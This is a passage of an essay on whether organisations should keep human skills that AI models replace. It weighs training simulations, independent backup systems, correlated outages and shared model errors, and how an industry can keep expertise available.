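Simulated audits leave out some of what juniors learn on real ones, such as how to deal with a client who is slow to hand over documents. Someone also has to decide the right answer to each exercise, so a firm should have its experts build and mark the exercises before they leave. If it waits until only the model can provide the answers, trainees will learn to agree with the model. The best evidence that a simulation works would come from testing its graduates on unfamiliar real cases without AI and comparing them with people who learned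 through ordinary junior work.

### The case for letting a skill go

Organisations have dropped many manual skills without regret, and some of the skills that AI models are replacing may not be worth keeping either. Three hours of lessons will not teach an officer to navigate reliably by the stars, so a navy worried about losing GPS might get more protection from a second electronic system that does not use the same satellites.

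Relying on people who rarely practise can be dangerous. Someone who has done a task twice in a year may confidently make a mistake, and NATS rejected a large manual team partly because it expected the extra staff to make too many errors. A plan that relies on such people may also discourage managers from paying for a better backup. If the work can wait, stopping it safely avoids this risk.

This argument is strong where the second system is independent or where stopping is safe for as long as the failure might last. But one event can disable both systems. When the Vermont hospital shut down its whole network, any backup software on that network would have gone down too. AI providers may share a data centre, and two have had trouble on the same morning.

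Even a small overlap in what causes a main system and its backup to fail can greatly increase the time both are down. Suppose each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of the main system's downtime comes from causes that also stop the backup, that rises to about nine and a half hours. Adding a third system that the same causes would stop would barely reduce that figure.

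Shared mistakes are harder to notice than shared outages. If two models misread a new law in the same way, comparing their answers will not reveal the error. Someone who assesses claims independently might catch it, but might not if they were trained on the models' past decisions.

People are useful in these situations only if they are good enough, which is a reason to keep a small, well-practised group for work that can't stop rather than give everyone light practice. Where delay does little harm, an organisation can give up the skill. Deciding whether to do so calls for more caution than most purchases, because an organisation can buy a second system in months but may need a decade to develop an expert.

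A firm can give up a skill more safely if another organisation keeps it. The Naval Academy had help restarting its course because the Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. If every insurer gives up manual assessment because it expects to hire experts from the others, there will be none to hire. A regulator or trade association could prevent this by paying a college or a few firms to keep teaching the work.
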